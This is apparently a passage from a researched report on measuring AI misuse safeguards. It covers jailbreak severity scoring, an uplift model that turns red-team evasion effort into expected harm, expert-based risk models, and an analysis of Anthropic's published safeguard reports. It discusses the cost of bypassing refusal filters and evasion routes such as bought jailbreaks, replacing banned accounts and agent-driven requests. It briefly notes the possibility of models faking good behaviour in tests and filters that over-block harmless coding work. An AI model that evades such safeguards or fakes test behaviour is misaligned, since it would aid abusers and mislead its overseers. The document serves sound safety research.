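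The new filter that blocks the jailbreak wrongly flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending computer systems. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, then blocking it made programmers' work harder and did nothing to hinder attackers.

### Scoring a jailbreak by gain and ease

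The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a rating scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels: none (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

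Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker further beyond the tools he already has |
| Breadth | The same technique works for more kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with AI |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

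Raters add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can't lower this level, but they can raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or the developer can't fix the problem soon. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad, easy and well known it is.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the date, because the attacker's alternatives improve over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak that produces the same output today rates 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

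By that standard, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would presumably also rate 0. Anthropic drafted the scale just after losing three weeks of sales over that jailbreak. But the rule is still sound for judging a single jailbreak, because fixing this one would not have stopped anyone from finding the same flaws with another model.

Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds to already available tools works less well if every developer applies the score separately. Suppose four companies sell models that can all find the same dangerous flaw once somebody jailbreaks them. Each company can point to the other three and give its own jailbreak a 0, so none of them fixes anything. If all four fixed their models together, attackers would lose the ability. A regulator would therefore need a second score that measures the gain over the tools that would remain after every company had fixed the same problem.

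Adding the scores comes closer to comparing gain with cost than it might seem. An easy jailbreak is a cheap one, so giving points for ease has the same effect as subtracting points for cost. And if each point stood for the same multiple on every axis, the total would measure the ratio of gain to cost, because

**log(gain / cost) = log(gain) − log(cost)**

For example, if each point meant a factor of ten, a jailbreak that was worth ten times as much but took ten times the effort would get the same total. An abuser profits when the ratio of gain to effort is above one, so misuse would be unprofitable below a certain total.

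Points on the draft scale do not stand for amounts of money or hours, and a point for ease may not be worth as much as a point for capability. No total on the scale therefore marks where misuse stops being worthwhile. The total also leaves out the chance of getting caught, and what an attacker would do with the capability affects it only when assessors consider the consequences severe.

Two very different jailbreaks can also end up with the same total, as these invented scores show.

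| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Jailbreak B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose jailbreak A gives expert-level help, but only to someone who can spend months finding it and has the skill to use it. A well-funded state agency might think that worth the effort. Jailbreak B is a public trick that gives slight help to anyone who tries it, so it would attract bored amateurs but hold little interest for the agency. The developer should probably respond to A by looking for signs of a few capable attackers, and to B by blocking the trick before thousands of people use it.

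The total is enough for a security team to decide which report to read first. To judge whether abusers will use a jailbreak, the team needs the four separate scores, an estimate of the hours or dollars behind the ease score, and a description of who would want the capability. The scale also covers only cyberattacks. Anthropic's cyber filters don't cover fraud or scams unless they involve malware or something similar, so a jailbreak that only helped scammers would need a different scale, which could measure the gain in dollars.

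## A model that turns evasion effort into a risk estimate

A red team might report that a beginner would need six weeks to get past a chatbot's refusal layer. Whether six weeks is enough depends on how long abusers are willing to work, how much the chatbot would then help them, and how much damage they would do. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues combines these quantities in a calculation they call an uplift model.

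The imaginary developer wants to show that its AI assistant adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm per year. The developer considers only attempts by lone novices that last more than two weeks.

The example follows five steps that the UK AI Security Institute recommends in its principles for evaluating safeguards. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all of this is enough. The institute also wants outsiders to gather or check some of the evidence. The principles leave the last step to the developer's judgement, and the uplift model is one way to quantify that judgement.

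### Measuring the effort

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the path to harm. They keep the set secret from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to the test. The red team then tries to get as many of the requests answered as it can. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's answer).

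The developer plots how many requests each member has got answered against the hours he has spent. The shape of this evasion-cost curve shows what kind of bypass he found. Suppose one member needs 40 hours to get his first answer and then gets 50 answers within the next hour. He has found something like a universal jailbreak, which takes a long time to find but almost no time to reuse. Another member gets one answer every two hours from the start. The first member needs 41 hours to get 50 answers and the second needs 100, but the second needs only 10 hours to get five. The faster route therefore depends on how many answers an abuser needs.

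The estimate is cautious only if the red team is better at evading the safeguards than the abusers are. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a bonus for succeeding, drop those who do much worse than the rest, and hire nobody who owns shares in the developer. Red-team members would be allowed to start with the easiest requests, though a real abuser would need answers to the hard ones too. They could also use anything available to a novice, including jailbreaks sold on the black market.

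The developer counts account bans as extra time instead of enforcing them, because red-team members who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. If a member works for 40 hours and would have lost five accounts, and a separate team finds that replacing an account takes three hours, the member's total is 55 hours. Experts then adjust the three hours for illegal methods that the second team can't try. This adjustment could be large, because five bans might add only a few minutes where a working account costs 26 cents.

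Repairing the filters daily causes a different problem, because the repairs would interrupt a red-team member less often than a real abuser. A red-team member with a universal jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered in one afternoon, while a real abuser would probably use a few answers a day and spend the rest of his time on other work. In the test, the developer therefore also retrains after every three successful requests.

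### From hours to harm

The model calculates the expected damage per year as

**R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

Here *a* is the expected number of misuse attempts per year, and *D* is the average damage if one succeeds. The variable *t* is the time a person spends on an attempt, and *f(t)* describes how common each length of time is among abusers. The function *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, and the integral averages that chance over all attempts.

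The developer needs three versions of *p(t)*: *p_none* if it doesn't release its assistant, *p_pre* if it releases the assistant without safeguards, and *p_post* if it releases it with them. Each gives its own value of *R*. The uplift is the damage that the safeguarded assistant adds:

**uplift = R_post − R_none**

Experts estimate *a*, *D*, *f(t)* and *p_none*, and use tests of the model's capabilities to estimate *p_pre*. The red team's results then convert *p_pre* into *p_post*:

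**p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)**

With an unguarded AI model, an abuser would make *Q* harmful requests per week and finish all *r* of his requests in *r/Q* weeks. *E(r)* is the extra time he needs to get past the safeguards for all *r* requests. Because this time varies from person to person, the risk model treats it as a random quantity.

For example, suppose an abuser makes 10 requests a week to an unguarded model, and the 60 requests he makes in six weeks give him a 3 percent chance of success. If safeguards add another six weeks, he needs 12 weeks to reach the same 3 percent. The safeguards delay the answers without making them worse, and some people will give up before they get them all.

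The published formula for *R_none* has a misprint, using *p_pre* where the paper's definitions require *p_none*. With *p_pre*, the uplift calculation would subtract the damage from an unguarded assistant, so any working safeguard would make the uplift negative.

### A worked example

Suppose 20 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and each success does $100 million of damage. Of these people, 70 percent give up after four weeks, 25 percent after 12 weeks and 5 percent after 26 weeks. Getting past the safeguards takes six weeks, after which the assistant answers everything.

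| Weeks invested | Attempts per year | Success without the assistant | Success with it unguarded | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 12 | 5 | 1% | 8% | 3% |
| 26 | 1 | 4% | 20% | 15% |
| **Expected damage per year** | | **$9 million** | **$88 million** | **$30 million** |

With the unguarded assistant, for instance, the 14 short attempts produce an average of 0.28 successes a year, the five longer ones 0.4 and the longest 0.2. Together they average 0.88 successes a year, or $88 million of damage.

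The safeguards reduce the uplift from $79 million to $21 million, mostly because some people give up early. The 14 least persistent would have caused $28 million of damage with an unguarded assistant, but now they cause none because they quit before they get past the safeguards. The most persistent abuser loses only six of his 26 weeks, and his chance of success falls from 20 percent to 15 percent. He makes one attempt in 20 but now accounts for half the remaining damage.

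Comparing averages would have missed the few abusers who would persist for half a year. The average abuser in the example spends about seven weeks trying, so a six-week obstacle seems to leave him almost no time to do harm. The developer needs to know how many of the persistent abusers there are, which is hard to estimate because they are rare. If they made up 10 percent of abusers instead of 5 percent, with fewer people giving up after four weeks, the uplift would be $32 million.

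The formula needs one correction when safeguards are strong. If evading them takes 12 weeks, the formula gives a person who works for 12 weeks no chance of success, although he would have a 1 percent chance without the assistant. He would presumably work without it, so the formula should use the higher of the two chances. The next table includes this correction and compares several kinds of safeguard. It assumes that an unguarded assistant would give a 1 percent chance of success after two weeks of work, 9 percent after 13 weeks and 10 percent after 14.

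| Cost of getting past the safeguards | Damage by 4-week group | Damage by 12-week group | Damage by 26-week group | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $28 million | $40 million | $20 million | $79 million |
| Six weeks, once | $0 | $15 million | $15 million | $21 million |
| Twelve weeks, once | $0 | $5 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| One extra week for each week of use | $14 million | $15 million | $9 million | $29 million |

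An obstacle that people have to overcome only once works best against the impatient, while persistent people are held back more by a safeguard that takes effort to evade at every use. The safeguard in the last row holds back the most persistent abuser more than even the 12-week obstacle does, but it lets the 14 casual ones make some progress. A developer that worries mainly about a few determined people might prefer it, even though the total uplift is higher than with the six-week obstacle.

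The average time needed to get past a safeguard can also be misleading. Suppose half the abusers find a leaked jailbreak and lose no time, while the other half need 12 weeks. The average is still six weeks, but the uplift is $42.5 million, twice as much as when everyone needs six weeks. A developer should therefore calculate the damage for each possible value of *E(r)* and average the results.

The model's estimate of the share of uplift that safeguards remove is more trustworthy than its estimate of the uplift that remains. In the main example, the safeguards remove about 73 percent of the uplift, and this figure doesn't depend on *a* or *D* because both multiply every term. If each success did $1 billion of damage instead of $100 million, the share would still be 73 percent, but the remaining uplift would be $210 million. A developer could therefore compare two versions of its safeguards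 without knowing *a* or *D*, but it would need both to show that the risk is below a threshold.

### If a universal jailbreak suddenly appears

Safeguards can weaken after release because the people attacking them far outnumber any red team. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing them and promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, restricting access if nothing else works.

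Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case to check whether responding within a month is fast enough. In each simulated deployment, novices start their attempts at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. The average risk across many runs crossed the threshold about three months after the jailbreak appeared, so a developer that responds within one month would act well before then.

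The danger rises only after a delay because the attack takes months of work. In the simulation, abusers keep their progress and continue as fast as if the assistant had no safeguards. In the worked example, someone who planned to spend 12 weeks and had used three of them looking for a way around the safeguards would have nine weeks of useful work left instead of six.

The inputs are illustrative. Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and the one-month response time as arbitrary. The result also depends on how far below the threshold the risk started. If the uplift in the worked example rose steadily from $21 million to $79 million over six months, it would pass a $50 million threshold after three months but a $25 million threshold in less than two weeks.

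The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when they start. That seems doubtful if the jailbreak makes the news, since people who had never considered an attack might try one while the method still works. In addition, a developer can restrict access only to a model it runs itself.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The uplift model has six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues concede that some are false, but argue that a developer can make each one cautious by choosing suitable inputs. This is easier for some assumptions than others.

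#### Time is the only cost

The model measures an abuser's effort only in time, but he can also spend money. Timm and colleagues estimated the price of a jailbreak in dollars, and someone who buys one may spend only an afternoon on it. The developer could convert the price into time, for instance by counting $2,000 as two weeks' pay. But the exchange rate differs between people, because $2,000 may represent more time to an unemployed man with months to spare and no savings than to a well-paid engineer. The imaginary developer partly addresses this by buying up jailbreaks that a novice could afford.

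Fear of punishment probably works mainly by keeping people from trying, so it belongs in *a*, the number of attempts. An identity check that deters half of all abusers would halve the damage in the worked example to $15 million, even if it didn't slow the other half down.

The model also assumes that an AI assistant changes only how much people achieve in a given time, not how many people try. If the safeguarded assistant doubled the number of attempts from 20 to 40, the expected damage would be $60 million and the uplift would be $51 million instead of $21 million. An assistant might also help an abuser do more damage when he succeeds, which would raise *D*. The developer can allow for both effects by using higher figures for the world with the assistant than for the world without it.

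#### Harm takes many requests

Three of the assumptions are that abusers need at least two weeks to succeed, make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded model, and benefit from only a fixed number of answers per day.

This may be reasonable for a biological weapon, but it fails for a fake photograph or a threatening letter, which take one request and a few minutes. Repairs every 24 hours and a promise to respond within a month are then both too slow to matter. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, and leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

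Even in a long project, an abuser wouldn't necessarily make the same requests. He could look up most of what he needs in a library and use a jailbreak only for the rest. If he needs six forbidden answers instead of 60, *E(r)* may be much lower than the developer assumed. The daily limit on useful answers is also doubtful if he uses an AI agent, which could work through hundreds of requests overnight. The developer can choose a higher limit, but that makes the safeguards appear weaker.

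#### Attempts are steady and independent

The model spreads a fixed number of attempts evenly over the year and treats them as unrelated. Real attempts may come in waves, for instance when one attack inspires imitators. Such waves don't change the average damage as long as *a* includes the imitators, but they make the worst years worse. A government preparing hospitals for a bad year would care more about the worst years than about the average.

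#### The model behaves normally in tests

The wider safety case also assumes that the assistant behaves the same in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to recheck this for each new model.

#### The alternative to the assistant

The uplift also depends on what abusers could do if the developer did not release its assistant. Suppose a free open-weight model already gives the three groups in the worked example 1, 5 and 12 percent chances of success. The expected damage is then $51 million before the developer releases anything. Its safeguarded assistant adds only $3 million, for a total of $54 million, because only the most persistent abuser does better with the assistant than with the free model.

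The developer could truthfully report an uplift of $3 million, although total damage is much higher than in the original example. A low uplift can mean that the developer's safeguards are strong or that safeguards elsewhere in the market are weak. A regulator should therefore ask for *R_post* and *R_none* as well as the difference between them.

### Adapting the model to lights and watermarks

A recording light doesn't fit the model, because defeating it costs little time and the harm comes from many small incidents. It also works only if somebody notices it. A simpler formula covers these points:

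**R = aD[1 − n(1 − s)]**

Here *a* is the number of times per year that wearers try to film someone secretly, and *D* is the harm each time they succeed. *n* is the chance that the person being filmed notices a working light, and *s* is the share of attempts in which the wearer has defeated the light. The formula assumes that people who notice the light can prevent the harm, for example by walking away.

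Suppose wearers make 1,000 such attempts, 10 percent of them with a defeated light, and people notice a working light 30 percent of the time. The wearers then succeed 730 times. If Meta made the light impossible to defeat, they would still succeed 700 times. If it instead raised the chance of noticing to 60 percent, they would succeed only 460 times. More of them would then have a reason to defeat the light, but even if the share of attempts with a defeated light rose from 10 to 30 percent, they would succeed 580 times. In this example, a more noticeable light prevents more harm than an unbreakable one.

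The price of defeating the light affects *s*. The company asks what share of abusers would pay $17 for covers or $100 for a modification, rather than how many weeks they would spend. Meta estimates that owners have tampered with less than 0.1 percent of its glasses, but that figure covers all owners, most of whom never film anyone secretly. The rate among those who do is probably much higher.

For a watermark, *n* is the chance that somebody checks the picture, the detector finds the mark and the viewer believes the result. The share *s* includes fakes from generators that add no watermark and fakes whose makers removed it. If only 5 percent of viewers check, even a watermark that nobody can remove prevents at most 5 percent of the harm. A platform that checks every upload automatically could bring *n* much closer to 100 percent for the pictures on its site.

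The promise to respond within a month also has to change for watermarks, because a company can't re-mark pictures already in circulation. The model would have to include the damage from every picture that abusers altered before the company replaced the mark, for as long as those pictures circulate.

### Risk models based on expert estimates

The red team can measure only one of the uplift model's inputs, and experts have to estimate most of the others. Several groups have tried to make these estimates systematically.

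*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a general procedure for estimating risk. Researchers choose a type of attack and break its risk into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step and the damage. They estimate these values for a world without AI, then ask experts how each would change as AI models solve harder test problems. Each expert gives a best guess and a range. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and calculates the total damage each time, producing a spread of results. A developer could then say, for example, that it is 90 percent confident that annual damage will exceed $1 billion.

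This procedure traces how an attack unfolds, while a safety case sets out an argument. The methodology paper presents the two as complementary because a developer can use a risk model's output as evidence in a safety case.

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. By the models' estimates, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine.

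The study also shows how fragile such estimates are. The researchers invited 43 security experts, and nine took part. These nine assessed only one of the attacks, ransomware against small companies, which required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, apparently because they had overlooked that value. For the other attacks, the researchers relied on a language model that played five different experts.

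When the researchers compared the two methods on the ransomware attack, the language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Once the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in damage could be more than ten times the language model's. For two kinds of attack, the models produced estimates in which AI reduced the damage, partly because the simulated experts had given narrower ranges than those in the starting data.

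The human experts' results were also very lopsided, with a few extreme possibilities pulling the average above the middle half of all results. A developer could therefore pass a safety threshold using the median but fail it using the average. Clymer and colleagues use the average, which is the right choice for expected harm but depends heavily on the extremes, where experts know least. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

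Their cyber models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so they estimate the damage from an unguarded model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, account for safeguards with an exposure factor, which equals 1 for a publicly available model and less than 1 if access is restricted. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion of cybercrime damage a year. Keeping the added damage below $1 billion would require an exposure factor of about 0.015, which means safeguards and access controls would have to prevent about 98.5 percent of it, compared with 73 percent in the worked example.

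The 1.5 percent figure is imprecise. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. At $100 billion, exposure could be as high as 7.4 percent, and at $1 trillion it would have to be below 0.74 percent. The calculation also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. If these cancelled three quarters of the extra damage from common crimes such as phishing, the total would fall to about $31 billion. Anterola and colleagues describe all their values as illustrative judgements, and they did not use the ranges to calculate a range for the result. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to give a figure.

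They call for independent audits of jailbreak resistance and identity checks to replace their guesses about exposure. Red-team results could help, because an evasion-cost curve and an estimate of abusers' patience together give an exposure factor directly. In the worked example, the safeguards cut the uplift from $79 million to $21 million, so the factor is about 0.27.

Experts can also estimate the effect of safeguards without a detailed model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but only to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against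 jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

These three figures correspond to *R_none*, *R_pre* and *R_post*, and they imply that the precautions would remove almost 90 percent of the added risk. But they cover jailbreak protection and DNA screening together, so they don't show how much either would achieve alone. A developer also couldn't use them to decide how strong the jailbreak protection has to be, such as whether six hours of resistance is enough or six weeks are needed.

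Medians also don't show how much forecasters disagree. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, a quarter of them put the chance at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter at 1 percent or more. If such an outbreak did $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss would be $50 million at the first probability and $10 billion at the second. A developer held to a $1 billion threshold could therefore pass or fail depending on which forecasters it asked.

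The forecasters' range narrowed after they saw the results of the laboratory trial and each other's answers, but they could agree and still be wrong. Specialist knowledge didn't guarantee accuracy either. The median virologist had expected 40 percent of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster 16 percent, but 5.2 percent did.

Other surveys cover more risks in less detail. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how likely different levels of harm were over five years, in two scenarios, for risks that ranged from discrimination to failures of AI systems. The results can help a government decide which risks to study first, but they are too broad to show how much risk would fall if jailbreaking a model took another week.

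No standard method has emerged. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Their workshop of 22 experts did not settle how to collect expert judgements, how to check a model against reality or who should keep it up to date. Jackson and colleagues want independent evaluators to be involved and developers to disclose more to some audiences than to others.

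Developers' estimates would be useful to publish even while they are poor. Clymer and colleagues put their uplift model on a public website where anyone can change the inputs. If a developer did the same with its real estimates, a critic who thought 10 percent of abusers would persist for half a year, rather than 5 percent, could enter that figure and see whether the estimated risk was still below the threshold.

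## What published safety documents quantify

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new filters to block help with biological weapons, and explained why it thought they were strong enough in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The report includes measured hours, prize money and an experiment on what a jailbreak was worth to its users, so it is a good place to start when asking how far developers quantify their safeguards.

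Four questions apply to any published safety document. Does the developer measure the cost of defeating the safeguard, and in what unit? Does it estimate the abuser's gain or the harm? Does it compare the cost with that gain or harm? Does it name a threshold at which a decision would change?

### Arguments, test results and announcements

A fair reading of a safety document depends on its type. In a safety case, a developer has to argue that the evidence shows the risk is acceptable. A system card mostly describes how a new model did in tests, and an announcement may describe the safeguards only as "strong".

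In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compared AI safety cases with those in older industries, starting with British nuclear power in 1965. Engineers in those industries identify hazards, assess and control the risks, set an acceptable level of risk and keep the case up to date until they retire the system. The paper criticizes AI safety cases for mostly covering the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions its makers made throughout the design, and a successful test flight is only part of the evidence.

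Anthropic avoids the term "safety case" for its own work. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) explained that the term implies rigorous methods and decades of accident statistics in other fields, which AI developers do not have. The company therefore calls its documents risk reports. The one Bowman described took about six months and was 60 pages long, but it covered sabotage by the AI, not misuse by customers.

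The May 2025 report is closer to a safety case for misuse. It describes the threats, presents evidence and argues that the safeguards meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard in Anthropic's own safety policy. The policy applies this standard to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### What 50 hours measures

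The report's main figure for the effort needed to defeat safeguards comes from the public challenge of February 2025, in which four of 339 people got answers to all eight forbidden questions. Those four needed 50 hours on average, and none needed less than about 33 (page 11).

The average covers only people who succeeded. All the participants together spent an estimated 3,700 hours, or 925 hours per success. At $200 an hour, a success costs about $10,000 by the first measure and $185,000 by the second. An expert who knows he is among the best can plan on something like the lower figure, while a criminal who has to hire people without knowing which are good should expect something closer to the higher one. If only the one entrant with a truly universal method counts as a success, the total rises to 3,700 hours per success.

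Even people who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours to answer the last one, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A real abuser has no grader to tell him which details are missing, so he would probably take longer.

The 50 hours come from a challenge in which people attacked an earlier set of filters than the one Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4. They used questions about chemical weapons, while the released filters at first covered only biological ones, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The released filters were also smaller and designed to refuse fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that they might be easier to defeat.

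In one automated test, by contrast, the new filters blocked 98.3 percent of a collection of attacks from an earlier bounty, while a system that had withstood thousands of hours of attempts blocked 93.1 percent. But a developer can prepare for known attacks, so this result is little help in estimating how long somebody would need to find a new one.

Anthropic also offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on quality. It calculated that the top reward pays $520 an hour for 50 hours of work (page 9). At that reward, someone who expects to need 925 hours would earn $28 an hour and have little reason to take part, unless they enjoy the work. The bounty and other tests found several working methods, but the report does not list what Anthropic paid for them, so readers can't use the bounty to work out a market price, as Schechter proposed.

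### What the jailbreak was worth

Anthropic also tested what an abuser would gain by defeating the safeguards (page 24). It asked 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology to spend up to 16 hours planning how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them.

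The group with the unguarded model wrote significantly better plans than either of the other groups. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only the internet. In the break-even condition, *G* was therefore close to zero for this jailbreak, and almost any price for it would have been too high.

With eight people in each group, though, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The jailbreak group also had technical problems and got an extra day to make up for them. Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might degrade the answers less.

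Scores from the public challenge suggest a smaller loss. The experts' eight questions each came with a list of details that an unguarded model usually gives. Across all eight, the successful jailbreaks produced about 69 percent as many of these details as the unguarded model, though on one question they produced slightly more than it did. Participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so someone more patient might have got more details.

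An important part of Anthropic's argument in 2025 was that even a successful jailbreak might not help much, because it lowers the quality of the model's answers. That argument is weaker now because, as described earlier, Anthropic's own researchers found in 2026 that the best jailbreaks hardly reduce the accuracy of its strongest models. They advised developers not to count on a loss of quality without testing for it.

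### A standard in words

Anthropic made some measurements of both the effort needed to defeat its safeguards and what abusers gain, but did not compare them. Its policy requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put "significant obstacles" in the way (page 6). The report gives no number of hours that would count as significant.

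Fifty hours is a little over a week of full-time work. In the previous section's example, abusers gave up after four, 12 or 26 weeks, so a fifty-hour delay would stop almost nobody as skilled as the red-teamers. It would matter much more to a beginner who needs ten times as long. Anthropic had the fifty-hour figure but would also have needed an estimate of abusers' skill and patience to complete this calculation.

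In a footnote, Anthropic says it counts only the harm that AI adds compared with a world where attackers had the tools of 2023. Its 2026 scale for rating jailbreaks instead uses the tools available now as the baseline. This choice affects the result. In the worked example, adding a free open-weight model to the baseline cut the assistant's uplift from $21 million to $3 million a year. A fixed baseline keeps the standard from weakening as free models improve, but a moving one is a better guide to what an abuser gains from defeating a particular safeguard today.

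The report contains one forecast that later evidence could contradict. Anthropic expected publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreaks to be available on one day in five to ten, or less often (page 17). An abuser who needs help on 20 separate days would need about 100 days if a jailbreak works on one day in five, and about 200 if it works on one day in ten. But if he can ask all his questions in one afternoon, he only has to wait for the first day on which a jailbreak works. The forecast is therefore reassuring only about projects that need dozens of questions over weeks or months, which are the ones Anthropic considered most likely.

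It based the forecast partly on how fast it could repair its filters. Training a new filter on variations of a known attack took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. In one experiment, this retraining cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. It also raised the share of advanced biology questions that the filter wrongly blocked from 17.9 percent to 21.5 percent.

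The closest Anthropic comes to comparing cost with gain is a plan to watch the black market for jailbreaks (page 19). If universal jailbreaks are worth more there than the bounty pays, people may sell them instead of reporting them, and Anthropic said it might then raise the bounty. This is sensible, but it compares only the two offers a finder might receive. Suppose a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and sells for $40,000. Raising the bounty to $50,000 would help by bringing it to Anthropic first, but the search would be profitable for a criminal with or without the increase. To learn that, Anthropic would have to compare the sale price with the cost of the search.

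On the same page, Anthropic commits to investigate and correct any "meaningful change" that could materially weaken its argument, and to do so within 30 days of learning about it. Only the deadline is quantified, and whether a change qualifies is a matter of judgement.

The next table gives the answers for this report and three shorter Anthropic documents.

| Document | Cost of defeating the safeguard | Gain or harm | Comparison | Threshold for a decision |
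|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, safeguards report, May 2025 | 50 hours on average for those who succeeded (p. 11) | Trial of 24 novices (p. 24); no estimate of total damage (p. 6) | None in numbers; would check jailbreaks' value against the bounty (p. 19) | "Significant obstacles" (p. 6); action within 30 days of a meaningful change (p. 19) |
| Anthropic, overview of ASL-3 protections, May 2025 | "Significant effort from experts", with no figure (p. 7) | Details of threats withheld (p. 6) | Refers to the safeguards report (p. 10) | "Robust to persistent attempts" (p. 5) |
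| Anthropic, statement on Fable 5, 12 June 2026 | "Very expensive to produce", with no figure | Other models could find the same flaws | Risk "comparable" to that of existing models, in words | A narrow jailbreak should not cause a recall |
| Anthropic, post on restoring Fable 5, 30 June 2026 | "Very costly and high-effort", with no figure | Tested whether other models gave the same results | Proposes to score capability gain and ease of use | Immediate response to the most severe jailbreaks |

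### "Very expensive to produce"

The two statements from June 2026 about the dispute over Claude Fable 5 make the strongest claims about cost with the least support, and neither gives an amount. Anthropic first wrote that it aimed to make universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce". Eighteen days later, it wrote that its filters made successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort".

A reader can set only rough limits on the cost of defeating the safeguards, because "very expensive" could describe either $15,000 or $1.5 million. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI's random search in July put the cost above $14,200. At $15,000, the cost would exceed the $10,000 budget of RAND's professional opportunist, but a crime syndicate could pay it many times over. At $1.5 million, most syndicates could not afford it either.

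Anthropic did propose a kind of threshold in its statement of 12 June, which said its safeguards reduced the risks from Fable 5 to a level comparable with models that other companies had already released. In the uplift model, a developer could express this by showing that *R_post* for the new model is no higher than for those earlier models. But this standard becomes looser whenever somebody releases a badly protected model. It also allows the risks from many models to add up to a large total, even if each model is no worse than the last.

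Anthropic's post of 30 June comes closer to a decision rule. The company said it would start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that someone was using to devastate power grids or banks. By then the harm would have begun, so the rule is more useful for organising an emergency response than for deciding whether a safeguard is strong enough to release.

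### Risk reports and system cards in 2026

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has since committed to keep at least the 2025 ASL-3 protections on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic defines the ASL-3 standard in words rather than numbers, so this minimum isn't quantified either.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report continues the argument of the safeguards report. It discusses threats from publicly known universal jailbreaks (page 73) and evidence about how available they are and how Anthropic fixes them (page 74). These pages are the right place to check the forecast of one day in five to ten.

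Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August revealed a gap in the company's safeguards that no figure for jailbreak resistance would have shown. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, from May 2025 until April 2026, the bioweapon filters did not run on Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

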